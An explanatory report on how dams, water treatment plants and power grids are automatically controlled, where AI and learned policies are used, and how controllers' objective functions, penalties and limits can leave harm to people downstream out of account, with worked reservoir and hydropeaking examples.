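# Automated control of dams, water systems and power grids: how it can harm people outside the system, and how it is kept safe

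## How dams, water systems and power grids are controlled, and where AI comes in

Automatic controllers run large dams, water networks and power grids for most of the day. Instruments measure reservoir levels, pipe pressures and electrical frequency. Industrial computers compare the readings with target values and operate gates, valves, pumps and switches to bring the readings closer to the targets. Human operators choose many of the targets, watch the results and take over when something looks wrong. Most of this equipment follows rules that engineers wrote. Machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from data, was first used mainly for forecasting. It now also produces advice for operators, and in a few places it controls equipment directly.

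Dams, water systems and power grids affect people who have no part in running them, such as anglers and swimmers below a dam, households at the end of a power line, and towns that drink water from a treatment plant. A controller acts on the target its designers chose and the measurements they supplied, so it takes no account of someone standing in the river unless the designers provided for that.

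### A gate that holds a reservoir level

A control loop, or closed loop, repeatedly measures a system, compares the measurement with a goal, and adjusts the system. For example, a control loop can operate the gate at the head of a spillway, the channel that carries surplus water past a dam. The gate sets how much water goes through.

This example uses an invented reservoir with a surface of 2 square kilometres. A sensor reads the water level. The controller, a device or program, turns that reading into a command for the actuator, the motor that moves the gate. The controller has to hold the level at 100.00 metres, which is called the setpoint. The river is on the other side of the gate. At the start, 60 cubic metres of water flow in every second and 60 flow out, so the level stays constant.

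Rain then lifts the inflow to 80. The surplus of 20 cubic metres a second raises the reservoir by 3.6 centimetres an hour, and the controller responds by a rule of this form:

release = 60 + 200 × error + 18 × (error added up over time)

The error is the height of the water above the setpoint in metres, and the controller adds it up over time in metre-hours. If the rule had only the term 200 × error, the level would settle 10 centimetres too high, because only a standing error of that size produces the extra 20 cubic metres a second. The added-up term removes the standing error. With both terms, the level peaks about 7 centimetres above the setpoint after five and a half hours and then returns to 100.00 metres. To bring the level back down, the gate must release more water than flows in, because each centimetre of excess level is 20,000 cubic metres of water. The release peaks near 83 cubic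 metres a second before it settles at 80, and nothing in the loop measures the river downstream.

In a real dam, the rule usually runs on a programmable logic controller, a rugged industrial computer that reads sensors and drives motors in a cycle repeated many times a second. A supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system gathers readings from many such devices, shows them to operators and sends their commands back. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote with eight other national agencies, lists dam control among the operations that can harm people or property.

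### Four layers, from milliseconds to seasons

Engineers use separate layers of control, running at different speeds, to supply the gate's setpoint and to stop the gate if the controller fails.

Protection is the fastest form of control. A short circuit on a power line can wreck equipment in a fraction of a second, so a protective relay measures current and voltage and opens a circuit breaker automatically, typically within about a tenth of a second. If the grid's frequency falls too far, other relays disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid, which is called load shedding. Dams have slower equivalents, such as a switch that cuts power to the gate motor when the gate reaches a fixed position, whatever the controller commands. Engineers choose the thresholds for these devices in advance, and the devices then act without waiting for a human decision.

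On a grid, regulation works over seconds. Frequency shows whether generation matches consumption, and it falls when consumption is higher. Each large turbine has a governor that admits more water or steam as frequency falls, and a control centre sends corrected setpoints to selected plants every few seconds. The deviations in frequency are small. *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, Idaho National Laboratory, 2025), a study of electricity transmission and distribution, points out that a drop of 0.2 hertz on a 60-hertz system is a major event, which a model must not mistake for noise. The spillway loop is also a form of regulation, although its reservoir responds over hours. The controller decides each adjustment, but an operator can change the setpoint or switch to manual control.

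Dispatch is the decision about how much each power plant produces over the next minutes or hours. In US wholesale markets, software recalculates it about every five minutes to find the cheapest combination that keeps lines and plants within their limits. Operators supervise the result and can change it. A dam's share of the dispatch determines how much water goes through its turbines, and so how much is left for the gate. A water company makes a similar choice about which pumps to run.

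Scheduling covers periods from days to seasons. Planners decide a day ahead which power stations to start, and months ahead which lines to take out for maintenance. For a reservoir, they draw up a curve of target levels through the year, low before the flood season and higher before a dry one, often under conditions that a licence or flood authority imposes. People make these decisions, including the choice of 100.00 metres, with help from forecasts and optimisation software.

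Each layer of control provides a setpoint or a limit for the faster layer below it. A bad inflow forecast can therefore cause a large release into the river even if no learned program controls the gate. For example, if the forecast underestimates a storm, planners may keep the reservoir too full, and a conventional controller then opens the gate wide when the storm arrives.

### What AI does in each layer at the end of 2026

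The software's authority matters more than the kind of model it uses. A forecasting program outputs a prediction. In advisory mode, a program recommends an action and a person decides whether to carry it out. Under direct control, the program operates equipment without a person's approval. It does so using a learned policy, which is a rule derived from data that maps the controller's inputs to its actions.

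In scheduling, AI's established use is forecasting. Santee Cooper, a utility in South Carolina, has teamed up with Google on forecasting, according to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*. Even forecasting is less common than the publicity suggests. *AI for the Grid*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, cites International Energy Agency surveys in which 70 per cent of grid operators reported using AI for asset management and planning, but only 23 per cent reported using it in daily operations such as forecasting demand. The operators preferred to keep software in an advisory role.

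The California Independent System Operator, which also coordinates reliability for much of the western United States, has the best-described advisory system in this layer. Its staff receive more than 700 requests a day to take generators or lines out of service. Khuhro reports in *Generative and Agentic AI in Grid Operations* that a set of language-model programs now checks over 500 next-day requests in under eight minutes each night, flags anomalies and cites its evidence. Reviewers make the final decisions. Khuhro works for OATI, the company that sells the system, so the praise should be treated with caution. Still, the project has moved into production since September 2025, when Stewart and colleagues described it as a pilot.

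US government money is going mostly into tools of this sort. The Genesis Mission is a federal programme that applies AI to scientific and engineering problems. The Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) reports that nearly 300 projects were selected in July, with the grid one of many subjects. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, lists the purposes of the grid work as managing operations, speeding up studies of new connections and supporting operators in real time. One tool for connection studies is Brookhaven National Laboratory's GridSearch. According to R&D World's *As U.S. power demand surges, Brookhaven taps AWS*, it screens thousands of possible connection points for large users such as data centres, using a model that predicts the state of the grid directly instead of solving the physical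 equations for every case. Brookhaven's Hendrik Hamann says this cuts the work from months to minutes. This planning happens months or years before any current flows. ExecutiveGov's *DOE Awards $159M to 12 Genesis Mission Phase II Projects* reports that another grid project, GridFM 2.0, had reached the programme's second phase by October.

In the dispatch layer, closer to real time, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) is working with Amazon Web Services on tools for control-room operators. PNNL's announcement, carried by AZoM, describes tests in the laboratory's own operating centre of software that combines pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of grid physics. The software might suggest, for instance, which lines to shut off during a wildfire, but a person decides. PNNL justifies the work partly by the speed of data centres, whose demand can change sharply within tens of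 milliseconds. This reasoning is somewhat strained, because people can't act on advice that quickly. Advice can help operators in the minutes before and after such a change, but automatic equipment still has to respond within the milliseconds.

Publicly reported cases of direct control are rarer on grids. Stewart and colleagues write that operators still approach fully autonomous optimisation "cautiously", and that researchers have studied reinforcement learning (training by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward) for frequency regulation, batteries and switching. Their main example of a working closed loop is Entergy Louisiana, where software uses smart-meter data to find transformers close to failure and has reportedly prevented 536 outages. In some cases crews replaced the transformers, which is not closed-loop control, and the account does not separate these from cases in which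 the system rerouted power by itself.

Machine-learning programs act more freely at the edges of the grid, where one mistake affects less of the system. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* describes systems already coming into use that automatically adjust heating and cooling in commercial buildings. In RAND's model of one very cold European week, these systems more than doubled energy reserves and cut average costs by around 10 per cent. CISA notes that some modern logic controllers run small pre-trained models for tasks such as load balancing.

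Protection has changed the least. Vendors have begun to offer software that adjusts protection settings in real time, but Stewart and colleagues put it in their highest consequence class. They also want a person to supervise any AI that controls a transmission breaker. Nobody can approve a trip that has to happen in a tenth of a second, so supervision must mostly mean approving the settings in advance. CISA says more bluntly that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control.

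### Water treatment, where learned policies already act

The clearest documented case of a learned policy acting without human approval is in drinking water treatment. K-water, South Korea's state water company, has operated an AI-run treatment plant at Hwaseong since 2022. According to the company presentation *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025), engineers trained separate models for eight stages of treatment on one to three years of plant data. Every one to five minutes, the models take in new measurements and set valve openings, chemical doses and equipment schedules. Most of them use standard prediction methods such as random forests, which average the output of many decision trees. They count as a learned policy because their predictions go straight to the equipment.

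Operators used to set the dose of coagulant, the chemical that makes fine dirt clump together and sink, by testing a sample, consulting a reference table and using their judgement. This took more than 30 minutes when the river changed suddenly. The new system measures the incoming water's temperature, acidity, cloudiness and conductivity, sorts the water into one of ten types, then predicts and applies the dose. It corrects the dose as it monitors the water quality.

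Outside descriptions agree that the plant is highly automated. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government described human involvement in the dosing as "minimal" at the plant, which has 25 employees. The American Water Works Association, whose leaders visited, reported on its website that AI runs the inlet valves, dosing and filtration. Blue Dot Network's *Hwaseong Water Treatment Plant*, a case study from an infrastructure certification scheme, reports that the plant adjusts to muddy water after heavy rain without manual intervention. Shin gives a 4 per cent reduction in chemicals at the development stage, while the Blue Dot case study gives 14 per cent. Shin's slides do not include a count of how often operators had to take over. Some functions are not autonomous. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant* page, the energy management system "suggests" operating plans.

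According to Shin, 43 K-water plants have the technology, and other Korean organisations are following. The Asia Business Daily's *SK Ecoplant "AI Efficiently Manages Water Treatment Facilities and Incinerators"* reports that SK ecoplant's wastewater software, which used to suggest settings, now applies them. A government research institute has demonstrated autonomous control of drinking-water treatment, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Maintaining Tap Water Quality with Fewer Chemicals*, and Busan Metropolitan City is preparing an autonomous plant for 2029.

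Little public information exists about AI control beyond water treatment. Few documented deployments, if any, let a learned policy move a dam's spillway gates or switch a transmission grid without human approval. This is only weak evidence that none exist, because operators seldom publish their control software. It is consistent, though, with CISA's advice that infrastructure owners limit active control by AI without a human in the loop.

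### Downstream harm and its three sources

Downstream harm means harm to people or property that a controller's actions affect but its goal, limits and measurements leave out. The word "downstream" comes from rivers, but the harm can also fall on a household at the far end of a power network. It has three sources, all of which can arise at the invented reservoir without AI.

One source of harm is a goal that doesn't account for it. Suppose a storm is coming and the operator lowers the setpoint from 100.00 to 99.70 metres to make room. The error jumps to 30 centimetres, so the rule increases the release by 60 cubic metres a second, and the river's flow doubles from 60 to 120 as fast as the motor can move the gate. This endangers an angler on a gravel bank even though the sensor is accurate and the program is correct, because the rule includes the reservoir's level but not how fast the river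 rises. Testing the software against its specification would not reveal the problem, since the specification has the same gap. RAND's researchers describe a similar risk on the grid, where a program that maximises overall performance might divert energy away from older, inefficient homes.

A fault in software or sensors can cause the same flood. If the level sensor drifts until it reads half a metre too high, the controller immediately releases an extra 100 cubic metres a second and keeps releasing surplus water until the false reading returns to the setpoint. By then, a million cubic metres have gone down the river unnecessarily. In 2020, an unintended gate opening at Cleveland Dam in British Columbia killed people in the river below. Duplicate sensors, checks for implausible readings and separate protective devices can guard against false measurements, which better goals for the controller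 would not correct.

Controllers that affect each other can also do harm when each one works as designed. If three identical reservoirs in a row each follow the rule above, and the inflow to the top one rises from 60 to 80 cubic metres a second, the first dam's release peaks near 83 because it has to drain the water it stored. The second dam receives that peak, adds its own stored water and reaches about 85, and the third reaches about 88. This simplified example ignores the water's travel time and the way a river channel flattens a wave, either of which changes the numbers. But an engineer who tested any one controller alone would see the reservoir level return neatly to its setpoint.

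Power grids have the same weakness, and their controllers can disturb one another even when they are not identical. Stewart and colleagues list synchronised AI responses that destabilise frequency or voltage as an operational risk. RAND's researchers ran thousands of simulations of a grid with several operators. As they gave AI to more of the operators, overall performance began to decline, because those with AI chose from a wider range of moves and those without it struggled to understand those moves and respond.

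## How a controller's goal is written, and how harm gets left out of it

The lowered setpoint at the invented reservoir endangered an angler because the rule behind it left out how fast the river rises. Such gaps are easier to find when an engineer writes the whole goal down. Schedulers and learned policies mostly share one form:

choose the actions that make the objective function as large as possible,
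given a model of how the system responds,
and given limits that every permitted action satisfies

The objective function is a single quantity, such as a day's revenue. The model predicts what each action leads to, and the limits rule some actions out. Anything missing from all three has no influence on which action scores best. The spillway rule had no explicit objective function, but engineers choose the numbers in such a rule to keep the level error small, so that is in effect its objective.

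### A reservoir in equations

The model of a reservoir starts from a water balance:

storage tomorrow = storage today + inflow − release − losses

The losses are evaporation and seepage. If the release goes through turbines, a second equation gives the electricity:

power = density of water × gravity × efficiency × head × flow

The head is the height through which the water falls. Suppose the invented reservoir has a power station with a head of 40 metres and an efficiency of 90 per cent. Its usual flow of 60 cubic metres a second then yields 1,000 × 9.81 × 0.9 × 40 × 60 watts, or 21.2 megawatts, and each further cubic metre a second adds 0.353 megawatts. The owner's objective is revenue:

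revenue = price × energy produced, added up over all hours

Suppose a hydropower plant sells electricity for $120 a megawatt-hour during four evening hours and $40 for the rest of the day, and its reservoir must end the day at the level where it began. Running the turbines at a steady 60 cubic metres of water a second earns about $27,100 a day. If the turbines can take 120, the most profitable plan runs them at 120 in the evening and 48 the rest of the day, and earns about $33,900. The river below the dam then rises every evening to two and a half times its daytime flow, a pattern called hydropeaking.

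These equations don't represent the river as a place where people might be, and this is normal. *Modeling Gaps in Hydropower Cascading System Models* (Ploussard, Livengood and Kincic, 2026) checks 131 articles on chains of hydropower reservoirs against a standard set of ten equations. About half of the articles assume that water released from one dam reaches the next at once, and only two represent how a pulse of water spreads out as it travels. About a quarter leave out water that bypasses the turbines. The equations include the next reservoir downstream, because one dam's release is the next one's inflow, but they represent the river between the dams as a delay at most.

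The ten equations also contain no limit on how fast a release may change and no required flow for irrigation or navigation. Modellers add such rules site by site, according to local law. Ploussard and colleagues found relatively few articles with an environmental objective, and they suggest that modellers more often treat environmental concerns as limits than as objectives. That seems right, but it means that a river without a written rule may get no protection from the model.

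### Four ways to add a second concern

Suppose a flow above 90 cubic metres a second covers the gravel bank where people fish. An engineer can include this in the control problem as a hard limit, a penalty term, part of a weighted sum or a ranked goal, and the controller behaves quite differently under each.

With a hard limit of 90, the best plan runs at 90 in the evening and 54 otherwise. It earns about $30,500 a day, which is $3,400 less than without the limit. The limit holds at any electricity price. But it doesn't reward staying well below 90, so the plan runs at exactly 90, and if the bank actually floods at 85, it will flood every evening.

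Hard limits can also conflict. If a storm sends 200 cubic metres a second into a full reservoir, no plan can satisfy both the river limit and the maximum level, so somebody has to decide beforehand which limit to break. The standard equations break the river limit. As Ploussard and colleagues explain, the flow that bypasses the turbines keeps the water balance solvable in extreme floods, and the only constraint on that flow is that it can't be negative.

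A penalty term avoids the contradiction by attaching a cost to each breach. For example, the objective could be revenue minus an hourly penalty of $20 for each cubic metre a second above 90. Moving one cubic metre a second from a cheap hour to an evening hour gains 0.353 × $80, or about $28. Running at 120 therefore brings in an extra $3,390 and costs $2,400 in penalties. The best plan under this objective is to flood the bank every evening, for a net gain of $990 each time.

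Raising the penalty to $30 keeps the flow at 90, but only at those prices. If the evening price goes to $200, the gain per unit rises to about $57 and the bank floods again. A penalty tuned on ordinary days can therefore fail when electricity is scarce. Squaring the excess, a common choice, penalizes large breaches heavily but small ones hardly at all. If the penalty in dollars per hour equals the square of the excess, the best plan at the original prices is a flow of about 104 cubic metres a second.

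Something like this may have happened in a simulation of the Baba hydropower plant in Ecuador. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management*, Campo Carrera and Udias (2025) trained seven versions of a controller. The reward was revenue minus penalties for high reservoir levels, inefficient turbine use, frequent starts and stops, and large flows over an uncontrolled spillway. When run on the river flows of 2015 to 2024, all seven versions earned 2 to 9 per cent more than the human operators had and cut the highest spillway flow by 7 to 9 per cent. They also started turbines more often, between 0.44 and 1.09 times a day against 0.36 historically, despite the penalty for frequent starts. The most likely explanation is that the extra revenue outweighed the penalty, though imperfect training could have the same effect. The version with the highest revenue did not have the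 lowest flood peak, and Campo Carrera and Udias acknowledge that the weighting of the goals is subjective.

Unlike a penalty, which applies only beyond a threshold, a weighted sum counts the second concern all the time. The engineer might maximise revenue minus $10 for every cubic metre a second of evening flow above the daytime flow. Someone has to choose the $10, usually before seeing its effects. In *Multiobjective Direct Policy Search Using Physically Based Operating Rules in Multireservoir Systems*, Ritter, Corzo and colleagues (2020) warn that weights fixed in advance can hide alternatives the decision-maker would have preferred. They propose computing many plans, keeping those that no other plan beats on every goal, and letting people choose among them. For the invented reservoir, the list would include revenue of $27,100 with a steady river, $30,500 with an evening flow of 90 cubic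 metres a second, and $33,900 with 120. A licensing authority could debate those figures more easily than a weight of $10.

Ranking the goals removes the need for an exchange rate between them. The program first finds the plans that do best on the top goal, then uses the second goal only to choose among them. The flood manual for Wivenhoe Dam in Queensland ranked its objectives, with the safety of the dam first. The wording of the top goal determines how much choice is left for the second. Many plans can satisfy "Keep the evening flow at or below 90", so the program can choose the most profitable of them. But if the top goal is "Make the highest flow of the day as low as possible", only the steady plan is left, and revenue has no effect on the choice.

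### A limit on probability at Lake Mendocino

A dam operator can set tomorrow's release, but next week's storage depends on rain that has not yet fallen, so a limit on storage has to allow for uncertainty. One way to do this is to limit the probability of a bad outcome, for example by requiring that the chance of overfilling the reservoir stay below 10 per cent.

Lake Mendocino in northern California is the best-known test of this idea. The US Army Corps of Engineers, which owns the dam, used to keep space for floods according to the season, regardless of the weather forecast. CBS News' *Lake Mendocino reservoir at capacity; will use new water release guidelines* reports that in 2013, when heavy December rain gave way to a dry winter, the Corps followed its flood rules and kept releasing water until May, which used up much of the summer supply. Forecast-informed reservoir operations replaced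 those rules and let the operators keep water when no large storm is forecast.

*Forecast Informed Reservoir Operations Using Ensemble Streamflow Predictions for a Multi-Purpose Reservoir*, by Delaney, Hartman and colleagues, describes the probabilistic version, which uses 61 forecasts of the river's flow over the next 15 days, all treated as equally likely. A program runs each forecast through a model of the reservoir and counts how many take storage above 111,000 acre-feet (137 million cubic metres). If 9 of the 61 do so on a given day, the risk for that day is about 15 per cent. Each of the 15 days has its own maximum allowed risk, called the risk tolerance. If the tolerance for that day were 10 per cent (an invented figure), no more than 6 forecasts could exceed the threshold, so the program would schedule the release of enough water to bring 3 of the 9 back below it.

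The tolerances decide how much flood risk people downstream bear in exchange for a fuller reservoir. To choose them, Delaney and colleagues simulated more than a thousand candidate sets on historical weather and scored each one:

score = (S + Q) × NoSpill

S measures how much stored water is left on 10 May, at the start of the dry season. Q is higher when less water passes the town of Hopland above its flood stage of 8,000 cubic feet a second (227 cubic metres a second). NoSpill is 0 if any water goes over the emergency spillway and 1 otherwise. The formula adds S and Q with equal weights, but any spill acts as a veto, which the researchers included because operators strongly disliked spills. They scaled S and Q by the difference between the best and worst candidates, so the effective weight of each depends on how much the candidates differ. Most flooding at Hopland comes from streams below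 the dam, so the candidates may differ little in flood volume. If so, a small change in flooding counts as much as a large change in stored water.

Delaney and colleagues repeated the selection five times, each time training on 16 years and testing on the other 10. Three of the trials produced the same tolerances. The trial whose training years left out the flood of February 1986 produced tolerances that caused a spill when tested on that flood, so it scored zero. The researchers call the tolerances they finally used "likely overfitted", meaning fitted too closely to the particular storms in the record.

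How an assessor measures harm can also change the conclusion. The Lake Mendocino FIRO Steering Committee's *Final Viability Assessment* compared the old rules with four forecast-based alternatives. It found no significant difference in flood risk when it counted only damage to buildings and their contents. When it also counted the people at risk, all four alternatives reduced the risk significantly along most of the river. An objective function that included only property damage would not have reflected this reduction.

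Forecast-based operation became permanent in October 2025. According to Scripps Institution of Oceanography's *New forecast-informed decision-making tool implemented at Coyote Valley Dam and Lake Mendocino* (2025), the revised manual lets the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers store up to 11,650 acre-feet in space it previously kept empty for floods. *Forecast-Informed Reservoir Operations*, by the local water agency, Sonoma Water, reports that the manual raised storage by 20 per cent in its first year. Sonoma Water runs the probabilistic program every day in the wet season and makes recommendations, which the Corps considers but does not have to follow. The probability limit may not be the binding rule, because the draft assessment for the Corps' *Coyote Valley Dam Lake Mendocino Water Control Manual Update* ties the extra storage to five-day forecasts that give a single predicted flow.

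### The DamEnv reward function, term by term

In reinforcement learning, the objective function is called a reward function. *Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, De Paola and colleagues, 2025) presents a public set of test problems for comparing learning methods. One of them, DamEnv, simulates a dam using daily records from Lake Como in Italy for 1946 to 2010. Once a day the policy requests a release, and the simulator returns a reward with five terms. In the formulas below, *d* is the demand for water, *a* is the release the policy requests, *r* is the release that actually happens and *m* is the minimum release.

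| Term | Formula | Whose loss it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Deficit | −max(*d* − max(*r* − *m*, 0), 0) | Water users who receive less than they need |
| Overflow | −1 if the lake passes its upper threshold | People on the lake shore |
| Starving | −1 if the lake falls below its lower threshold | Later water users, and others who need water in the lake |
| Waste | −max(*r* − *d*, 0) | Later water users, who lose stored water |
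| Clipping | −(*a* − *r*)² | Nobody's: it discourages impossible requests |

The user sets a weight for each term, and the weights matter because the terms have different scales. If every weight is 1, a day of overflow counts as much as a shortage of one cubic metre a second. Each day of overflow counts the same whether the lake is a centimetre or a metre above the threshold.

The formulas have no term for the river below the lake, and they count its minimum flow as a loss. Suppose demand is 150 cubic metres a second and the minimum release is 5, the simulator's default. A release of 150 leaves a deficit of 5, because the first formula subtracts the minimum release before counting what users receive. A release of 155 removes the deficit but adds 5 of waste. If deficit and waste are weighted equally, the policy loses 5 points either way.

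High flows reduce the reward only because they count as wasted water. When the lake rises above 1.25 metres, the simulator overrides the policy and sets the release from its outflow curve, which gives about 480 cubic metres a second at that level. Just below that level, the policy may release as little as 5 cubic metres a second. The waste term penalises water released beyond demand by the same amount whether the river can carry the flow or floods a village. A rapid increase in the release has no penalty of its own. The policy couldn't reliably limit the increase anyway, because its inputs (the lake level, average past demand and the time of year) don't include its previous release.

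DamEnv is a benchmark, not a design for a real dam, and its stated aim is to meet demand without overflow. In tests on 13 separate years, Salaorni and colleagues found that a standard learning method earned more reward than four simple rules and avoided overflows much better. This result supports the learning method only for the losses listed in the table.

### How harm drops out

The simplest way to leave harm out of a controller's goal is to leave the affected people out of the model. On the Nechí River in Colombia, five reservoirs supply about 15 per cent of the country's electricity, and their operator runs them for revenue. Ritter and colleagues report that floods cause deaths and damage downstream almost every year, yet the operating rules include flood hazard and altered river flow only as rigid limits, if at all. The operator would therefore earn nothing for choosing a schedule that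 made the floods somewhat smaller, although this doesn't show that the dams cause the floods.

Ritter and colleagues added both concerns as objectives, but their flood measure still leaves out a harm. It takes the highest flow of each year and assumes no hazard as long as that flow stays within the capacity of the last dam's turbines. This simplification is reasonable for judging flood risk to towns, but it gives a score of zero to a sudden release through the turbines, which could sweep someone off a gravel bank.

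Sometimes the designer considers the people who could be harmed, but the controller doesn't measure or model the danger to them. The spillway controller has no gauge in the river, and a model with daily time steps can't represent a flow that doubles within an hour. Adding a term for that danger to the objective has no effect until someone also installs the gauge or shortens the time step.

A plan can also cause harm after it ends. The revenue plan above had to return the reservoir to its starting level by midnight. Without that condition, water left at midnight would have no value in the calculation, and the best plan would release as much of it as the turbines could pass. The top metre of the invented reservoir would bring in at least $7,800 today, but the calculation would leave out the shortage this causes in August. Planners guard against this by fixing the final level or by giving stored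 water a value. At Lake Mendocino, the score for storage on 10 May makes a program that looks only 15 days ahead account for the summer.

Averages and totals also hide harm, even when the data needed to detect it are included. A river can have a mean flow of 60 cubic metres a second whether it runs steadily or swings between 48 and 120. The flood score at Lake Mendocino adds up flood water over all the simulated years, so ten small floods count the same as one flood ten times as large, though the large flood is likely to be far more dangerous. To measure altered flow, Ritter and colleagues sort each month's flows by size and compare them with the natural river's. This discards the order of the flows, so a month of large daily swings can look identical to a month with one slow rise and fall.

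Finally, the harm may be included in the objective and measured in time but given the wrong weight, as with the $20 penalty. This case is the easiest to repair once someone notices it, because only a number has to change. It may also be the hardest to notice, because a reviewer who asks whether the objective includes the river will be told that it does.

### Negative side effects and a causal definition of harm

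In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, by Amodei, Olah and colleagues, called this family of problems "negative side effects", meaning damage that a program does to parts of its surroundings that its objective leaves out. In the paper's example, a robot carrying a box across a room knocks over a vase because the shortest path runs through it. Designers can't list in advance everything a robot might damage, so the paper suggested a general penalty for having an impact on the surroundings.

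Researchers later tried to define that penalty precisely. Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018 to penalise actions that make previously reachable situations unreachable. Turner and colleagues proposed in 2020 to penalise changes in the program's ability to achieve other, unrelated goals. Both methods need a baseline, a description of how things would otherwise have been, and researchers tested them mostly in small simulated worlds. Water engineers had independently arrived at something similar. The flow-alteration objective on the Nechí, which follows a method hydrologists published in 2007, is in effect an impact penalty with the natural river as its baseline.

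The baseline for a dam is hard to choose. If it is today's flow, the controller is penalized when the river rises naturally in spring. If it is "doing nothing", someone has to decide whether that means leaving the gate where it is, following the usual schedule or having no dam.

Richens, Beard and Thompson, in *Counterfactual harm* (2022), put the same choice at the centre of a formal definition. An action harms a person to the extent that the person would have been better off under a default action:

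harm = expected value of max(0, well-being under the default − actual well-being)

Harm is how much worse off a person is than they would have been under the default action, averaged over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen. Benefit is how much better off they are, averaged in the same way. Richens and colleagues prove that an action's expected gain over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. A program that maximises expected well-being will therefore accept any extra harm that comes with an equal amount of extra benefit.

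Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 per cent of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Another cures 80 per cent and kills the other 20 per cent. Both give a survival rate of 80 per cent, but the first harms nobody, while half of those killed by the second, or 10 per cent of all patients, would have lived without it. Survival rates alone don't show this difference, because it depends on what would have happened without treatment. To make a program choose the first treatment, Richens and colleagues subtract the harm from its objective, multiplied by a chosen number that sets how strongly the program avoids harm.

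The definition carries over to rivers fairly well. An engineer can rerun a flood in a hydraulic model with a different gate schedule, whereas a doctor can't treat the same patient twice. Suppose a storm sends 200 cubic metres a second into the invented reservoir, the dam releases at most 150, and a farm floods at 140. The release did the farmer no harm compared with a river that has no dam, since the farm would have flooded anyway. It did harm the farmer compared with a schedule that emptied part of the reservoir before the storm and kept the peak at 110. Richens and colleagues suggest standard clinical practice as the default for judging medical negligence. The equivalent for a dam would be what a competent operator would have done with the forecast available at the time.

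Their formula concerns one person's well-being, so an operator has to apply it to each person separately. If the operator applied it to the total for a whole valley, gains to electricity customers would cancel the farmer's loss. Someone also has to list the people to include. The definition separates harm from the absence of benefit, but the calculation still misses any harm to an angler who isn't in the model.

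### Limits and duties in place of a complete model

No model can include everyone whom a dam, a water network or a power grid affects, and demanding one would only produce larger models with gaps that are harder to notice. This is a strong objection to the whole approach, but protecting people doesn't always require a model of them, since it may be enough to know how the harm happens.

At Lake Mendocino, for example, young salmon can be stranded on gravel bars if releases change too fast. The operating rules therefore limit how quickly the release may rise or fall, and Delaney and colleagues included those limits in their simulations. The limits protect the fish even though no sensor counts them and the score has no term for them. Likewise, a limit on how fast the river may rise protects an angler even if nobody knows the angler is there.

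A limit of this kind is reliable only if the study behind it is sound. When the turbines of the last dam on the Nechí stop, the dam releases 2 cubic metres a second, which meets its legal minimum. Ritter and colleagues point out that this is far below natural flows and affects the river's ecosystem. The optimiser can therefore keep every schedule within the law and still leave the river nearly dry.

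A duty of care, the legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm, covers some of what a fixed limit misses. It binds the operator whatever the controller's equations contain. An operator who learns that families have begun to swim below the dam can't justify doing nothing on the grounds that the licence sets no limit on the river's rise. Operators usually respond by adding a new limit to the controller. An engineer can do this in a day with an explicit optimisation model, but Ploussard and colleagues note that statistical and machine-learning models struggle to stay accurate when operating rules change, because there is little data from operation under the new rules.

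## River releases that follow the price of power

A limit added to a dam's controller costs the owner money for as long as the licence lasts. The cost and the benefit to the river depend heavily on how tight the limit is and which other limits already apply. An example small enough to check by hand shows why.

### One day at a plant that follows the price

The plant in this example has a head of 50 metres, an efficiency of 90 per cent and turbines that can pass up to 100 cubic metres a second. Each cubic metre a second of flow generates 0.441 megawatts. The river supplies a steady 30 cubic metres a second. The reservoir has ample room to hold water back but must end the day at the level where it began. Power sells at €90 a megawatt-hour for eight consecutive hours and at €30 for the other sixteen.

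A unit of water here means a flow of one cubic metre a second for an hour, which is 3,600 cubic metres. The river delivers 720 units a day. A unit earns €39.73 in a high-price hour and €13.24 in a low-price hour, so moving one from a high-price hour to a low-price hour costs the owner €26.49.

With no limits on river flow, the most profitable plan sends all 720 units through the turbines in the hours when power is expensive and earns €28,606. A steady release of 30 cubic metres a second would earn €15,892. The most profitable plan leaves the channel below the dam dry for sixteen hours, apart from seepage and side streams, then releases an average of 90 cubic metres a second for eight hours.

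A minimum flow of 10 cubic metres a second forces 160 units into the cheap hours. Revenue falls by €4,238 to €24,368, and 560 units remain for the expensive hours. Every way of spreading those 560 units over the eight hours earns the same revenue. One plan jumps from 10 to 100 cubic metres a second at once, stays there for five hours and drops to 20 for the last three. Another releases 35, 60, 85, 100, 100, 85, 60 and 35 in successive hours. An optimisation program may return either. In a real plant, turbine efficiency varies with flow and would usually break the tie, but this would not take account of the people or fish in the river.

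The gentler of these plans never changes the flow by more than 25 cubic metres a second from one hour to the next, so a ramp-rate limit of 25 would cost the owner nothing. A limit of 20 would reduce revenue. Starting from 10, the flow could reach only 30, 50, 70 and 90 in the first four high-price hours, and it would have to come down the same way in the last four. That uses 480 units, 80 too few. The best plan starts the rise one hour early and finishes the fall one hour late. Each extra unit released in one of those two low-price hours allows one more unit in each of the four neighbouring high-price hours, so 16 extra units there allow 64 more at the high price. The flows are then 10, 18, 38, 58, 78, 98, 98, 78, 58, 38, 18 and 10, staying at 10 for the rest of the day, and revenue is €23,944.

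| Limits on the river | Highest flow (m³/s) | Largest change in an hour (m³/s) | Revenue a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, steady 90 in the dear hours | 90 | 90 | €28,606 |
| Minimum flow of 10, most abrupt plan | 100 | 90 | €24,368 |
| Minimum flow of 10, change of at most 25 an hour | 100 | 25 | €24,368 |
| Minimum flow of 10, change of at most 20 an hour | 98 | 20 | €23,944 |
| Minimum flow of 10, change of at most 10 an hour | 74 | 10 | €22,098 |
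| Steady release | 30 | 0 | €15,892 |

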